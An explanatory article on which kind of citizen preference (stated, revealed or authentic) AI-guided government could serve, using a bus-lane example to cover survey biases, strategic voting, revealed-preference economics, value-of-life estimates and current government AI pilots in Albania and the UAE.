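# Whose preferences an AI-guided government should serve: authentic, stated and revealed preferences

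## Three meanings of what citizens want

AI-guided government is the use of artificial intelligence to choose or shape public policy. To serve its citizens, such a government needs some account of what they want. Officials can base that account on what people say, what people do, or an estimate of what people would want if they knew the facts and weren't being manipulated. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, says that democracy requires tools for collecting voters' preferences and that machine learning could readily change these tools.

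Suppose a town is deciding whether to turn a parking lane on its main street into a bus lane. In a survey, 60% of residents say they want the bus lane, but 70% of residents drive every day, so at least 30% must do both. Hardly anyone has seen the planned timetable. Some opponents might change their minds if a bus came every six minutes, and some supporters might prefer to keep the parking if it came only twice an hour. A council trying to do what residents want could defend either decision.

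A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, a vote, a consultation response or a written instruction. The residents' survey answers are stated preferences. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from the choices they make. People who drove this morning chose between driving and the current bus service. An observer who concludes that they would rather keep the parking lane than have a bus lane is inferring their preference about a choice they weren't given. Stated and revealed preferences are together called expressed preferences, since both start from something a person said or did.

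An authentic preference is what a person wants, or would want, under conditions that make the want their own, such as adequate information, reflection and freedom from manipulation. Philosophers disagree about which conditions count. In the town, an authentic preference is roughly what a resident would choose after reading the timetable and thinking it over. The council can give the timetable to a few hundred residents and ask them again, but it can only estimate what everyone else would choose. An authentic preference can also match an expressed one. A resident who already knows the timetable and asks for the bus lane may be right about what she wants.

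### From wants to numbers

A preference model is a formal or statistical representation of what people want, which an AI system uses to predict their views or score policies. It can be a simple table of survey answers by neighbourhood or a large language model (a system that generates text) supplied with data about individual residents.

Many preference models contain a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Here is a toy version for one resident. Set the utility of keeping the parking lane at zero, and let the utility of the bus lane be

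$$U(\text{bus lane}) = a \cdot s - b \cdot p$$

where $s$ is the number of minutes she would save on a bus trip, $p$ is the number of extra minutes she would spend looking for a parking space, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights she puts on each. Say the lane saves 6 minutes and costs 4. If her survey answers suggest that she weighs the minutes equally, so that $a = b = 1$, the bus lane scores 2 and beats the parking. If her daily driving suggests that she cares half as much about bus minutes, so that $a = 0.5$, the bus lane scores −1 and loses. An estimate of how she would weigh them after a month of frequent buses might give yet another value. The formula is the same each time. What changes the recommendation is the kind of preference that someone used to set the weights, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell which kind it was.

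When one resident chooses between two outcomes, only the order of the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 0 mean the same as scores of 200 and 0. Adding scores across residents also assumes that one person's points are worth as much as another's. This is part of the problem of aggregation, the combining of many people's preferences into one ranking or decision.

*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no established science for choosing a government's goal function, the number it tries to make as high as possible. The paper adds that some researchers question whether optimisation suits social systems at all, because a single number leaves too much out, and that things people care about but cannot easily measure, such as friendship and trust, may get lost. For example, if neighbours also stop and talk in the parking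 lane, the toy formula $a \cdot s - b \cdot p$ does not count the loss of that meeting place.

### Four steps of AI guidance

"AI-guided" covers very different arrangements, which can be ordered by how much an AI system does to turn what citizens want into a decision.

1. Summarising what citizens submit. The town receives 4,000 comments about the lane, and a system groups them into themes for an official to read. The comments still exist, so anyone with access can check the summary against them.
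2. Predicting what citizens would say. Most residents never wrote in. A system estimates their answers from their age, their address or their replies to earlier surveys. The council can check these predictions only by asking some of the residents concerned.
3. Scoring policies against a preference model. A system compares the bus lane, the parking lane and perhaps a rush-hour bus lane, and ranks them by how well each would satisfy the residents in the model. Officials still choose, but somebody has already settled which preferences go into the model and how to add them up.
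4. Making binding decisions. The system's choice takes effect without any person having to approve it.

Research is also under way beyond the summarising step. In their handbook, Pournaras and colleagues describe a chapter by Talmon and co-authors on AI that fills in people's partly stated preferences, helps them delegate their votes, and designs voting rules.

The scale is rough. A system can make binding decisions without any model of what citizens want, as when software issues a parking fine. An official who signs every recommendation without reading it has in practice handed over the decision, even if the law gives it to the official. A government's place on the scale therefore depends on what its officials do with the system's output, and public announcements are weak evidence of that.

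### Where governments stand in late 2026

In public participation, most documented uses of AI summarise what people submit or make it easier for them to take part. The broadest survey is the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a study of 50 cases in 22 countries produced with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Of its nine types of application, the most widespread are "sense-making" (sorting and analysing large amounts of text), virtual assistants and translation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) gives the example of Cambridge in England, where an AI tool cut the time needed to analyse consultation responses by about half in 2024. Local governments lead, mostly through pilots and one-off projects. The study's chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen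 participation in policymaking* cautions that its cases, which came from desk research, do not generalise to all such uses. It also reports that fewer than one in three people in the OECD's 2023 trust survey expected their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. According to the OECD, there is agreement in the literature that AI cannot repair this disconnection between participation and policy.

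Albania and the United Arab Emirates have brought AI much closer to cabinet decisions, though neither has clearly given it binding power over policy. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, named a virtual assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement. Its task, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), was to assess each bid for a public contract independently. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, the Tirana Times reported, and Rama later told procurement officials, in remarks published by the Albanian Government, that the competent commission would still make the final decision using Diella's information. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that no machine carries democratic legitimacy. Every decision with public effect, he said in the speech covered by Zëri's *Rama* (2026), must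 still have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account. The week before that speech, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) had reported that the agency behind Diella was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging. Diella also does not fit the scale well, since judging bids against tender rules requires no model of what Albanians want.

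The Emirati plan comes nearer to scoring policies. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government* (2025) announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes it as an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards. In September 2026 the government launched a "Cabinet AI Advisor", a set of 32 assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact and make recommendations, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). In *Emirati experts* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, one expert used a transport policy to illustrate how the system could trace effects on the economy, infrastructure and society.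 The experts insisted that it would not replace ministers' judgement. But the government also aims to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) within two years, for "more autonomous execution and decision-making", according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026). Neither Khaleej Times nor WAM mentions residents' preferences among the things the advisers weigh, so their reports don't show whose wants, if any, the assessments reflect.

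### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists faced a version of this problem long before computers. They distinguished delegates, who do what the people they represent ask or would ask, from trustees, who act on a judgement of what is best for those people. A delegate for the town would vote for the bus lane because most residents asked for it. A trustee would study the timetable, the shops' takings and the air quality, and might then vote against it.

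The classic defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's speech to the electors of Bristol in November 1774. Henry Cruger, the other member of Parliament Bristol had just elected, had declared that his will ought to give way to that of the voters. Burke granted that constituents' wishes should have great weight with a member, but he refused to treat them as orders. "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment," he told them. He argued that it made little sense for members to deliberate in Parliament if people hundreds of miles away had already settled the conclusion without hearing the arguments. He also thought that a member should serve the interest of the whole nation, even where Bristol's interest ran against it.

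James Madison, a framer of the United States Constitution, reached a similar view because he worried about majorities. In Federalist No. 10 (1787), he argued that elected representatives could "refine and enlarge the public views", and that their decisions might serve the public good better than those the people would make directly. He also warned that people with sinister designs might win the votes and then betray the voters. He thought a large republic, with more candidates and more competing interests, would make that harder.

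An AI system could fill either role. One that predicts how each resident would answer and votes accordingly is a delegate, even for residents nobody has asked. One that scores the bus lane by its effect on residents' health, whatever they think of it, is a trustee. A system that follows authentic preferences is harder to classify. It may override what residents said, as a trustee would, but it is still supposed to defer to what they want, not to someone else's view of what is good for them. If fully informed residents would still choose parking over cleaner air, their authentic preference is for parking, but a trustee might build the bus lane anyway.

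Burke's argument does not automatically apply to an AI trustee. He asked Bristol's voters to trust the judgement of a man who would sit through the debates and whom they could dismiss. They effectively did dismiss him in 1780, when he withdrew from the election because he had lost so much support, partly by backing freer trade with Ireland against the wishes of local merchants. Rama tries to keep that kind of accountability when software does much of the work by insisting on a name that people can call to answer. Some theorists go further and hold that citizens must have accepted the preference model, or the procedure that produces it, before a government may act on it.

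### Duties that do not rest on preferences

A government might know exactly what its citizens want and still not know what it should do. Suppose disabled residents can reach the clinic only from spaces in the parking lane. If they have a right to that access, the council must protect it in some form, even if 95% of residents would rather give the whole lane to buses.

A designer can handle such a duty in two ways. One is to have the utility function treat access to the clinic as one more quantity to add up, in which case a large enough majority will outweigh it. The other is to rule out every policy that cuts off access and let the system score only what remains, which protects access however large the majority is. Rights may still rest on preferences, because people want to live under a government that respects them, but those people hardly want a right that lapses whenever a survey goes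 against it. Madison raised the same difficulty in Congress in 1789, when members debated whether to give voters a constitutional right to instruct their representatives. He asked whether a representative would be free to obey an instruction to violate the constitution.

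## Stated preferences: surveys, consultations and votes

To produce the town's figure of 60% support for the bus lane, somebody wrote a question, residents answered it with varying care, and an official turned the answers into a number for the council. Each step can distort the result, even when everyone involved is honest.

### From question to answer

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by describing the same options in different words. In the best-known example, published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group chose between the same two programmes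 described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. Critics have replied that some people read "save 200" as "save at least 200", so the two versions weren't quite equivalent. Even so, a health ministry that ran only one version would have found a large majority without learning that the other wording reversed it.

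Some respondents have no settled view. Philip Converse, an American political scientist, concluded this in 1964 from interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If they had been slowly changing their minds, their answers should have matched less well after four years than after two, but they matched about equally well. Converse inferred that a minority held firm opinions and that the rest were answering more or less at random, and he called the random answers "non-attitudes". Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce much of the same instability in people who did have opinions.

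John Zaller offered an account between the two in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People pick up reasons for and against a policy from the news and from each other, and they keep the ones that fit their existing loyalties. When an interviewer calls, they answer from whichever reasons come to mind. Suppose a resident has heard four reasons for the bus lane and two against it. If she answers from the first reason she thinks of, and each is equally likely to come first, she will support the lane in two surveys out of three. Asking her about traffic jams just beforehand would change those odds.

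Zaller argues that a person's answer to a survey question is a sample from a range of answers they might have given. The designer of a preference model can estimate that range by asking the person several times in different words, but not from a single recorded "yes". Deliberative polls try to bring more of people's reasons into their answers by giving them information and time to talk before asking.

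### Answers about money

Governments can use contingent valuation surveys to find out how much people want a public good that isn't sold, such as an unspoilt coastline, by asking what they would pay for it. The main appeal of these surveys is that they can detect losses that don't change people's behaviour. A person who will never visit a remote bay may still mind when oil ruins it, even though she has no holiday to cancel.

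The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the US government to write rules for assessing damage from spills. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) therefore appointed a panel of experts to judge whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to use. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) found several criticisms of the method compelling. In one study, people offered as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Defenders of the method pointed out that the questionnaire had described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", which may have made the programmes sound alike. The panel also doubted that a household offering $50 to prevent one kind of damage would pay $50 for every other kind, since the total might exceed its income.

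The panel still thought the method could work under strict conditions. It recommended that interviewers question a random sample, preferably face to face, and ask people how they would vote in a referendum on the programme. Interviewers should describe the programme fully, remind people of their other expenses and of similar places that remain undamaged, and let them decline to choose. The panel would consider a survey unreliable if many people refused to take part, didn't understand the task or didn't believe the scenario, or if the amount they offered to pay barely changed with the size of the damage. A judge or jury could use a survey that met these conditions as a starting point for deciding damages.

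The panel also expected people to say they would pay more than they actually would, a gap known as hypothetical bias. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, gathered 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, but the mean was 2.60 because a few comparisons had very high ratios, the largest being 25. A review by Kanya (2019) found a pooled ratio of 1.79, and *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, reports a factor of two.

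The choice of correction can determine whether a policy goes ahead. If residents say they would pay $30 each for the bus lane, dividing by 1.35 gives about $22 and dividing by 2.60 gives less than $12. A lane that costs $15 per resident would therefore be worth its cost under the first correction but not the second. Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the stated amount. By their estimate, a stated $10 needed almost no correction, while a stated $32.50 was about double what people would pay. A single correction factor would therefore be wrong for most surveys.

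Asking better questions does more to reduce the gap between stated and actual choices than adjusting the answers afterwards. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) drew on 131 studies and found that useful techniques include "cheap talk", a script that warns people about overstatement before they answer, and "consequentiality", which means convincing them that their answers could affect the decision. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) reported that the warning works better when the interviewer also reminds people of their budget or of substitutes.

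### What people say in public

People sometimes misrepresent their preferences because they believe they face social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran named "preference falsification" in 1987. Suppose the shopkeepers on the main street make life unpleasant for anyone who supports the bus lane. Supporters start telling their neighbours that they like the parking. The remaining supporters then feel more alone, and some of them do the same. A majority can end up opposing the lane in public even though most people privately favour it.

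Kuran used this mechanism to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak up before she will. Imagine ten residents who all privately want the lane, with thresholds of one, two, three and so on up to ten. Nobody speaks, because nobody is willing to go first. Then an eleventh resident moves in and says she wants the lane. The person with a threshold of one joins her, which is enough for the person with a threshold of two, and soon all ten have spoken, though none of them has changed her mind. Kuran interpreted the 1989 collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in this way. A preference model trained on public statements there would have shown broad support for them until shortly before they fell.

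Secret ballots limit the damage, because nobody can see how a person voted and punish them for it. A government that relied instead on signed comments or on records of what named citizens told a chatbot would lose that protection.

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much people are hiding. James Kuklinski, Michael Cobb and Martin Gilens used one in a well-known 1997 study of racial attitudes in the United States. Interviewers read one random group a list of three things that might make people angry, such as a higher petrol tax, and asked only how many of them did. Another random group heard the same three items plus a fourth, a black family moving in next door. Among white Southerners, the average count was 1.95 for the short list and 2.37 for the long one. Because the groups were random, the difference of 0.42 implies that the fourth item angered about 42% of white Southerners.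 Only those who answered "four" revealed that it angered them. The method estimates a share of a group, not any individual's answer, so it can expose an error in a preference model's totals but can't correct the entry for any one resident.

### Strategic answers

People may also misreport in complete privacy, because a false answer gets them a better result. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards this. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings without using chance, provided at least three options can win. Under such a rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or some voter can sometimes get a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking while everyone else's rankings stay the same.

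Suppose seven residents sit on a panel that must choose between the parking, a rush-hour bus lane and an all-day bus lane. A tie leaves the parking in place. These are their true rankings:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Parking | Rush-hour lane | All-day lane |
| 3 | Rush-hour lane | Parking | All-day lane |
| 1 | All-day lane | Rush-hour lane | Parking |

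If each resident votes for their favourite, the parking and the rush-hour lane tie at three votes each and the parking stays. That is the worst outcome for the resident who wants the all-day lane. If she votes for the rush-hour lane instead, it wins four to three.

The council might switch to scoring the whole ranking, with two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. With honest rankings, the rush-hour lane now wins with 10 points, to 9 for the parking and 2 for the all-day lane. But the new rule lets a different group gain by lying. If one resident who prefers the parking moves the rush-hour lane from second place to last, the lane drops to 9 points and ties with the parking, so the parking stays.

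It is unclear how often this matters in practice, because a strategic voter needs a fair idea of how the others will vote. The council can also avoid the problem when the options fit on a line and each resident likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite. All seven rankings here fit a line running from no bus lane to an all-day one. If the council puts the seven favourites in order along that line and chooses the middle one, the rush-hour lane, nobody can gain by lying. Decisions that combine bus lanes with taxes and school places rarely fit on a line.

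A citizen with an AI delegate faces a related choice, which is how much to tell it. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, studied this choice with a mathematical model of two people. Each wants some value $\theta$, and the AI starts from a guess $\mu$ about what people in general want. A person reveals a share $\alpha$ of the relevant information about herself, and her delegate's expected estimate of her preference is

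$$E[\theta'] = \lambda(\alpha)\,\theta + (1-\lambda(\alpha))\,\mu$$

where the weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as she reveals more. The joint decision is the average of the two estimates. Each person's loss is the squared distance between that decision and what she wanted, plus a cost of revealing information, which becomes infinite at full disclosure.

Say two neighbours each want three more buses an hour than the AI assumes, so that $\mu = 0$ and $\theta = 3$. With the functions that Chen and colleagues chose for their simulations, the first neighbour picks $\alpha_1$ to minimise

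$$\left(3 - \frac{3\alpha_1 + 3\alpha_2}{2}\right)^2 - \ln(1-\alpha_1)$$

and the second does the same for $\alpha_2$. Setting the derivative to zero with both shares equal gives $9(1-\alpha)^2 = 1$, so each reveals two-thirds. The delegates ask for two more buses and the neighbours get two, although they agreed on three, because each left some of the explaining to the other. If one neighbour wants three more buses and the other three fewer, each reveals eight-ninths to stop the other from pulling the decision away. The decision then lands halfway between them, exactly where it would have landed if they had spoken for themselves.

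In this model nobody reveals everything, and people whose wants are close to the AI's starting guess reveal nothing. The guess therefore keeps some influence over every decision, except where opposite errors cancel out, so whoever sets it has some influence too. Chen and colleagues did not test the model on people. In the model, people can withhold information but can't lie. If they could lie, averaging would reward exaggeration. For example, if one resident wants three more buses and her neighbour truthfully asks for no change, she can get three by claiming to want six.

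### Who answers a consultation

People who respond to an open consultation select themselves, unlike survey participants, whom researchers choose. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted the public on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The United States received 326 comments, about one per million inhabitants, while Colombia received 73 and Australia 510. Academics sent 57.5% of the Colombian responses, and only one response was classified as coming from an individual. In Australia, individuals wrote 36% of the published submissions and firms about 24%.

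Individuals wrote 74% of the American comments, but Aaronson and Moreno concluded that the people who replied were insiders. The agency had announced the consultation mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks and an official notice, and it had asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions.

The governments also used the comments differently. Colombia's ministry closed its consultation after just over a week and published the final plan six days later, keeping the draft's structure and content. Australia held roundtables and an online town hall, and its interim report responded to particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. Even so, Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the three governments was truly responsive. AI policy is unusually technical, and a consultation about a bus lane would probably attract a wider range of people, though still weighted towards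 those with strong feelings and free time.

An AI summary of the comments can't include the views of people who never wrote in, and it can lose part of what the others wrote. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that each act of compression determines what an institution learns. A system that sorts the town's 4,000 comments by theme may group a shopper who wants a space near the bakery with a wheelchair user who has no other way to reach the clinic, and the official reads "concerns about parking". Counting comments can also mislead. If one bus driver points out that the buses can't make the turn by the church, that matters more than 500 comments from people who like buses, but a summary organised by frequency could easily leave it out.

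Noveck wants summaries to be faithful to what people said, to preserve their disagreements and to let readers trace each point back to the original comments. The people whose views a summary represents should be able to contest it, and the government should show how their comments bear on the decision. An official can test the first three requirements by picking fifty comments at random and looking for them in the summary.

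### A test against real votes

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) tested whether survey answers predict what people do by comparing them with real votes in Switzerland. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet giving each applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and degree of integration, and they accepted or rejected the applicant by secret ballot. In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities about invented applicants whose characteristics were varied at random. Most versions of the survey asked respondents to make the same decision as the voters.

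In the real votes, the rejection rate for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than for similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best survey design showed respondents two applicants side by side in a table, and their answers reproduced that penalty almost exactly. Across 21 effects of applicants' characteristics, the estimates from this design differed from the real votes by 2 percentage points on average and by 9 at most. This was a hard test because more than ten years separated the votes from the survey, and people might well have hidden such a bias from a researcher.

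The survey was much worse at predicting how many applicants would be rejected. The best design implied that voters would reject about 21% of the real applicants, but they had rejected 37%. Many respondents also seem to have paid little attention. Even in that design, 56% accepted every applicant. The figure rose to 72% when the survey described one applicant at a time in a short paragraph, the format closest to the real leaflets. In that format, the penalty for origin almost disappeared. When Hainmueller and colleagues ran a similar survey on students and staff at a university in Zurich, the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants vanished and one estimate was off by 28 points. Anyone who builds simulated respondents from the answers of an unrepresentative sample should expect similar errors.

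These results are consistent with the NOAA panel's observation that market researchers predict relative demand better than absolute demand. If a survey finds that residents care more about how often the bus comes than about the price of parking, and that 60% support a proposal, a council can put more trust in the first finding.

An accurate model of these voters' preferences would discriminate by national origin, which the Swiss constitution forbids. A government that used one would still have to rule out some decisions before consulting the model's scores.

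### Collective outcomes and reasons

One advantage of asking people what they want, rather than watching what they do, is that they can speak about outcomes that none of them can choose alone. A resident who drives to work is making the best of the current bus service, and she cannot create a bus lane through anything she buys or any journey she makes. In a survey or a vote, she can say that she would like the whole town to have one. Similarly, someone who cares about a bay she will never visit can say that she wants it protected, even though she cannot protect it by herself.

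People can also explain their answers, and the explanation can change what an answer means. The NOAA panel wanted interviewers to ask everyone why they had voted yes or no on paying to prevent a spill, and it expected some to say that the oil companies should pay. Someone who votes no for that reason may value the coast very highly, but a model that recorded only her vote would put its value to her at zero. In the town, a resident might oppose the bus lane because her father needs to park near the clinic. Once the council knows that, it can reserve two spaces for disabled drivers and ask her again.

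## Revealed preferences: inferring wants from behaviour

The council could also study what residents do instead of asking them what they want. Ticket machines count the people who take the bus, and parking meters record how long drivers stay and what they pay. These records include residents who never answer surveys. They are also harder to exaggerate, because a driver who wanted to look keener on parking would have to buy more of it. But to infer what residents want from these records, the council needs a theory of how their behaviour relates to their wants.

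### Samuelson's consistency test

The American economist Paul Samuelson supplied one in 1938. He wanted to explain what people buy without assuming that economists could measure utility. If a person buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, Samuelson took her to prefer the first. His weak axiom of revealed preference requires her to stick to that: if she ever chooses bundle A when she could afford B, she must never choose B when she could afford A. Write $p_1 \cdot x_1$ for the cost of bundle $x_1$ at the prices $p_1$. If she buys $x_1$ at prices $p_1$ and a different bundle $x_2$ at prices $p_2$, the axiom is

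$$p_1 \cdot x_1 \ge p_1 \cdot x_2 \;\Rightarrow\; p_2 \cdot x_2 < p_2 \cdot x_1$$

Suppose a resident spends all of a weekly travel budget on bus trips and parking. Bundle A is 8 trips and 4 hours of parking, and bundle B is 4 trips and 10 hours.

| Week | Price of a trip | Price of an hour | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $20 | $18 | A |
| 2 | $3 | $1 | $28 | $22 | B |
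| 3 | $1 | $2 | $16 | $24 | B |

In week 1 she picked A although B would have cost less, so she prefers A. Buying B in week 2 doesn't contradict this, because she had only $22 and A would have cost $28. In week 3 she bought B although she could easily have afforded A, which breaks the axiom.

She may have made a mistake in week 3, her tastes may have changed, or she may have been driving her father to the clinic every day. The receipts look the same in all three cases. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that inconsistent choices can be sensible. For example, a polite guest may take an apple from a bowl of two but leave it when it is the last one.

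Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's purchases pass a related test, which also rules out longer loops (A over B, B over C, C over A), then some utility function accounts for all of them. An economist can therefore build a utility function from receipts alone. But passing the test shows only that the purchases are consistent, and a resident who always believes the bus is later than it really is could still pass every week.

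### Choices with noise

Most people aren't consistent enough for Samuelson's test, and the same resident may take the bus on Monday and drive on Tuesday for no particular reason. Machine-learning researchers who infer preferences from behaviour usually allow for this with a model called Boltzmann rationality, which Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise. The probability that a person makes choice $c$ is

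$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the expected utility of the choice $c$, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

Say the bus is on time 80% of the time, which is worth 3 to her, and late 20% of the time, which is worth −2. Its expected utility is $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 2 = 2$. Driving is worth 1. The probability that she takes the bus is then

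$$P(\text{bus}) = \frac{e^{2\beta}}{e^{2\beta} + e^{\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ this is 52%, so she is close to tossing a coin. At $\beta = 5$ it is 99.3%.

An observer has to work backwards from choices to utilities. If a resident takes the bus on 73 days out of 100, the formula implies that $\beta$ times the difference in utility is about 1. The difference could be 1 with $\beta = 1$, or 2 with $\beta = 0.5$. From these choices alone, the council can't distinguish a mild preference that she follows carefully from a strong one that she follows carelessly. If it assumes the same $\beta$ for everyone, it will interpret careless choices as evidence of weaker preferences.

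Economists can reach the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, but that part of their utility varies from day to day in ways the observer can't see. Daniel McFadden used a model of this kind in the early 1970s to forecast how many commuters around San Francisco would use BART, a rail system that was not yet fully open. He studied how people traded time against money on the trips they already made, and predicted that 6.3% would use BART. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual share was 6.2%. Such a close match was partly luck, but the method lets a planner predict choices people haven't yet faced. The council could use it to estimate how many residents would ride buses in a bus lane, though the estimate wouldn't show how many of them wanted the lane.

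Tan and colleagues mainly object that people's errors are often systematic. Random errors cancel out over many observations, but someone who overestimates small risks gets them wrong in the same direction every time. A modeller who treats her choices as noisy but unbiased will mistake this error for a preference. The modeller could add known biases one by one, but may miss some. The modeller also can't learn the errors from the data alone, because without some assumption about them, any behaviour is compatible with any goal.

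### A price for safety

For decades, governments have inferred preferences from behaviour to put a price on safety. A transport department considering a crash barrier has to weigh its cost against the deaths it would prevent. The usual tool is the value of a statistical life, the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. In an example from the OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*, people would pay $50 on average to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Among 100,000 people, that comes to $5 million for each expected death prevented.

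People rarely buy safety by itself, so economists look at wages. Imagine two warehouse jobs with the same hours, skills and location. One carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,420 more. Workers who are just willing to take it have put a price on the risk:

$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\$1{,}420}{1/10{,}000} = \$14.2 \text{ million}$$

The wages are invented, but the result is the current U.S. figure. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. A barrier that would prevent one death every four years is therefore worth about $3.6 million a year, not counting the injuries it would prevent. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) values injuries at fractions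 of the same figure, according to their severity.

Real jobs differ in more than risk, so economists use statistics to separate extra pay for danger from extra pay for skill or night shifts. Their results vary widely. Trottenberg and Rivkin (2013), in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, set the method that the department still uses. They identified 15 wage studies based on a full count of fatal workplace injuries and averaged nine of them to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars, which the department has since raised for inflation and real income growth. They left out two studies, with estimates of about $22 million and $36 million, as implausibly high. Averaging all twelve studies that gave an overall estimate would have produced about $12.4 million. So the official figure depends on what workers did and on which results the officials found believable.

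The method assumes that workers know the risks. If the warehouse workers believed the extra risk was only 1 in 20,000, they were demanding $28.4 million per statistical death, and the analyst has undervalued their safety by half. Trottenberg and Rivkin acknowledge the problem but add that workers may know the dangers of their own site better than researchers who rely on national averages. The department also applies one value to everyone, whatever their age or income, although richer people will generally pay more for the same safety. Using a single value is a policy decision, since researchers do estimate separate values for different groups.

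Much regulation depends on these numbers. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* cites a review of 115 major US federal regulations in which lower mortality risk accounted for 70% of the total benefits.

Britain got its official value of life by asking people. According to the tribute *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety*, the British economist Michael Jones-Lee proposed a way to infer the value of life from surveys as a doctoral student in the late 1960s. In the early 1980s he worked with psychologists on a project for the Department of Transport. *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2020) traces the official value of £1 million in 1997 prices, later updated to £1.6 million in 2010 prices, to a very small survey of the public in the 1990s. That survey split a hard question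 into two easier ones. In simplified form, if a person would pay £5,000 to avoid a certain injury, and would accept a 0.5% risk of death to avoid the same injury, her value of life is £5,000 divided by 0.005, or £1 million.

Chilton and colleagues pointed out that the government's use of such an old survey assumed that attitudes to safety had hardly changed in twenty years. They recommended a new survey, partly because Britain lacked suitable behavioural data for valuing an extra year of life. The OECD reports that official values in the United States and Canada are generally higher than European ones, even after adjusting for income. The same crash barrier might therefore be judged worth building in Ohio but not in Kent, even if people in both places value their lives equally.

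### Show or tell

A citizen could tell an AI agent what she wants or let it learn from what she does. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two approaches in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each participant first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a certain payment and a gamble on a larger one. They then wrote instructions describing how they liked to choose, while able to see their earlier choices. Ellis and Huang gave the choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, and the written instructions to another. Each copy predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs. The participants also made those choices, without knowing that the researchers would use them to score the predictions. Because the AI agents' choices could determine a participant's bonus, she had a reason to write useful instructions.

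The agent given the choices predicted 74% of later choices correctly, and the agent given the instructions predicted 71%. The difference is statistically significant but small, at less than half a choice per person. An agent that knew nothing about the participant got 65%, so the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions six. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices did as well as the AI agent, at 75%.

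Two informative earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the written instructions. Two easy choices, where one lottery was clearly better, raised accuracy only to 68%.

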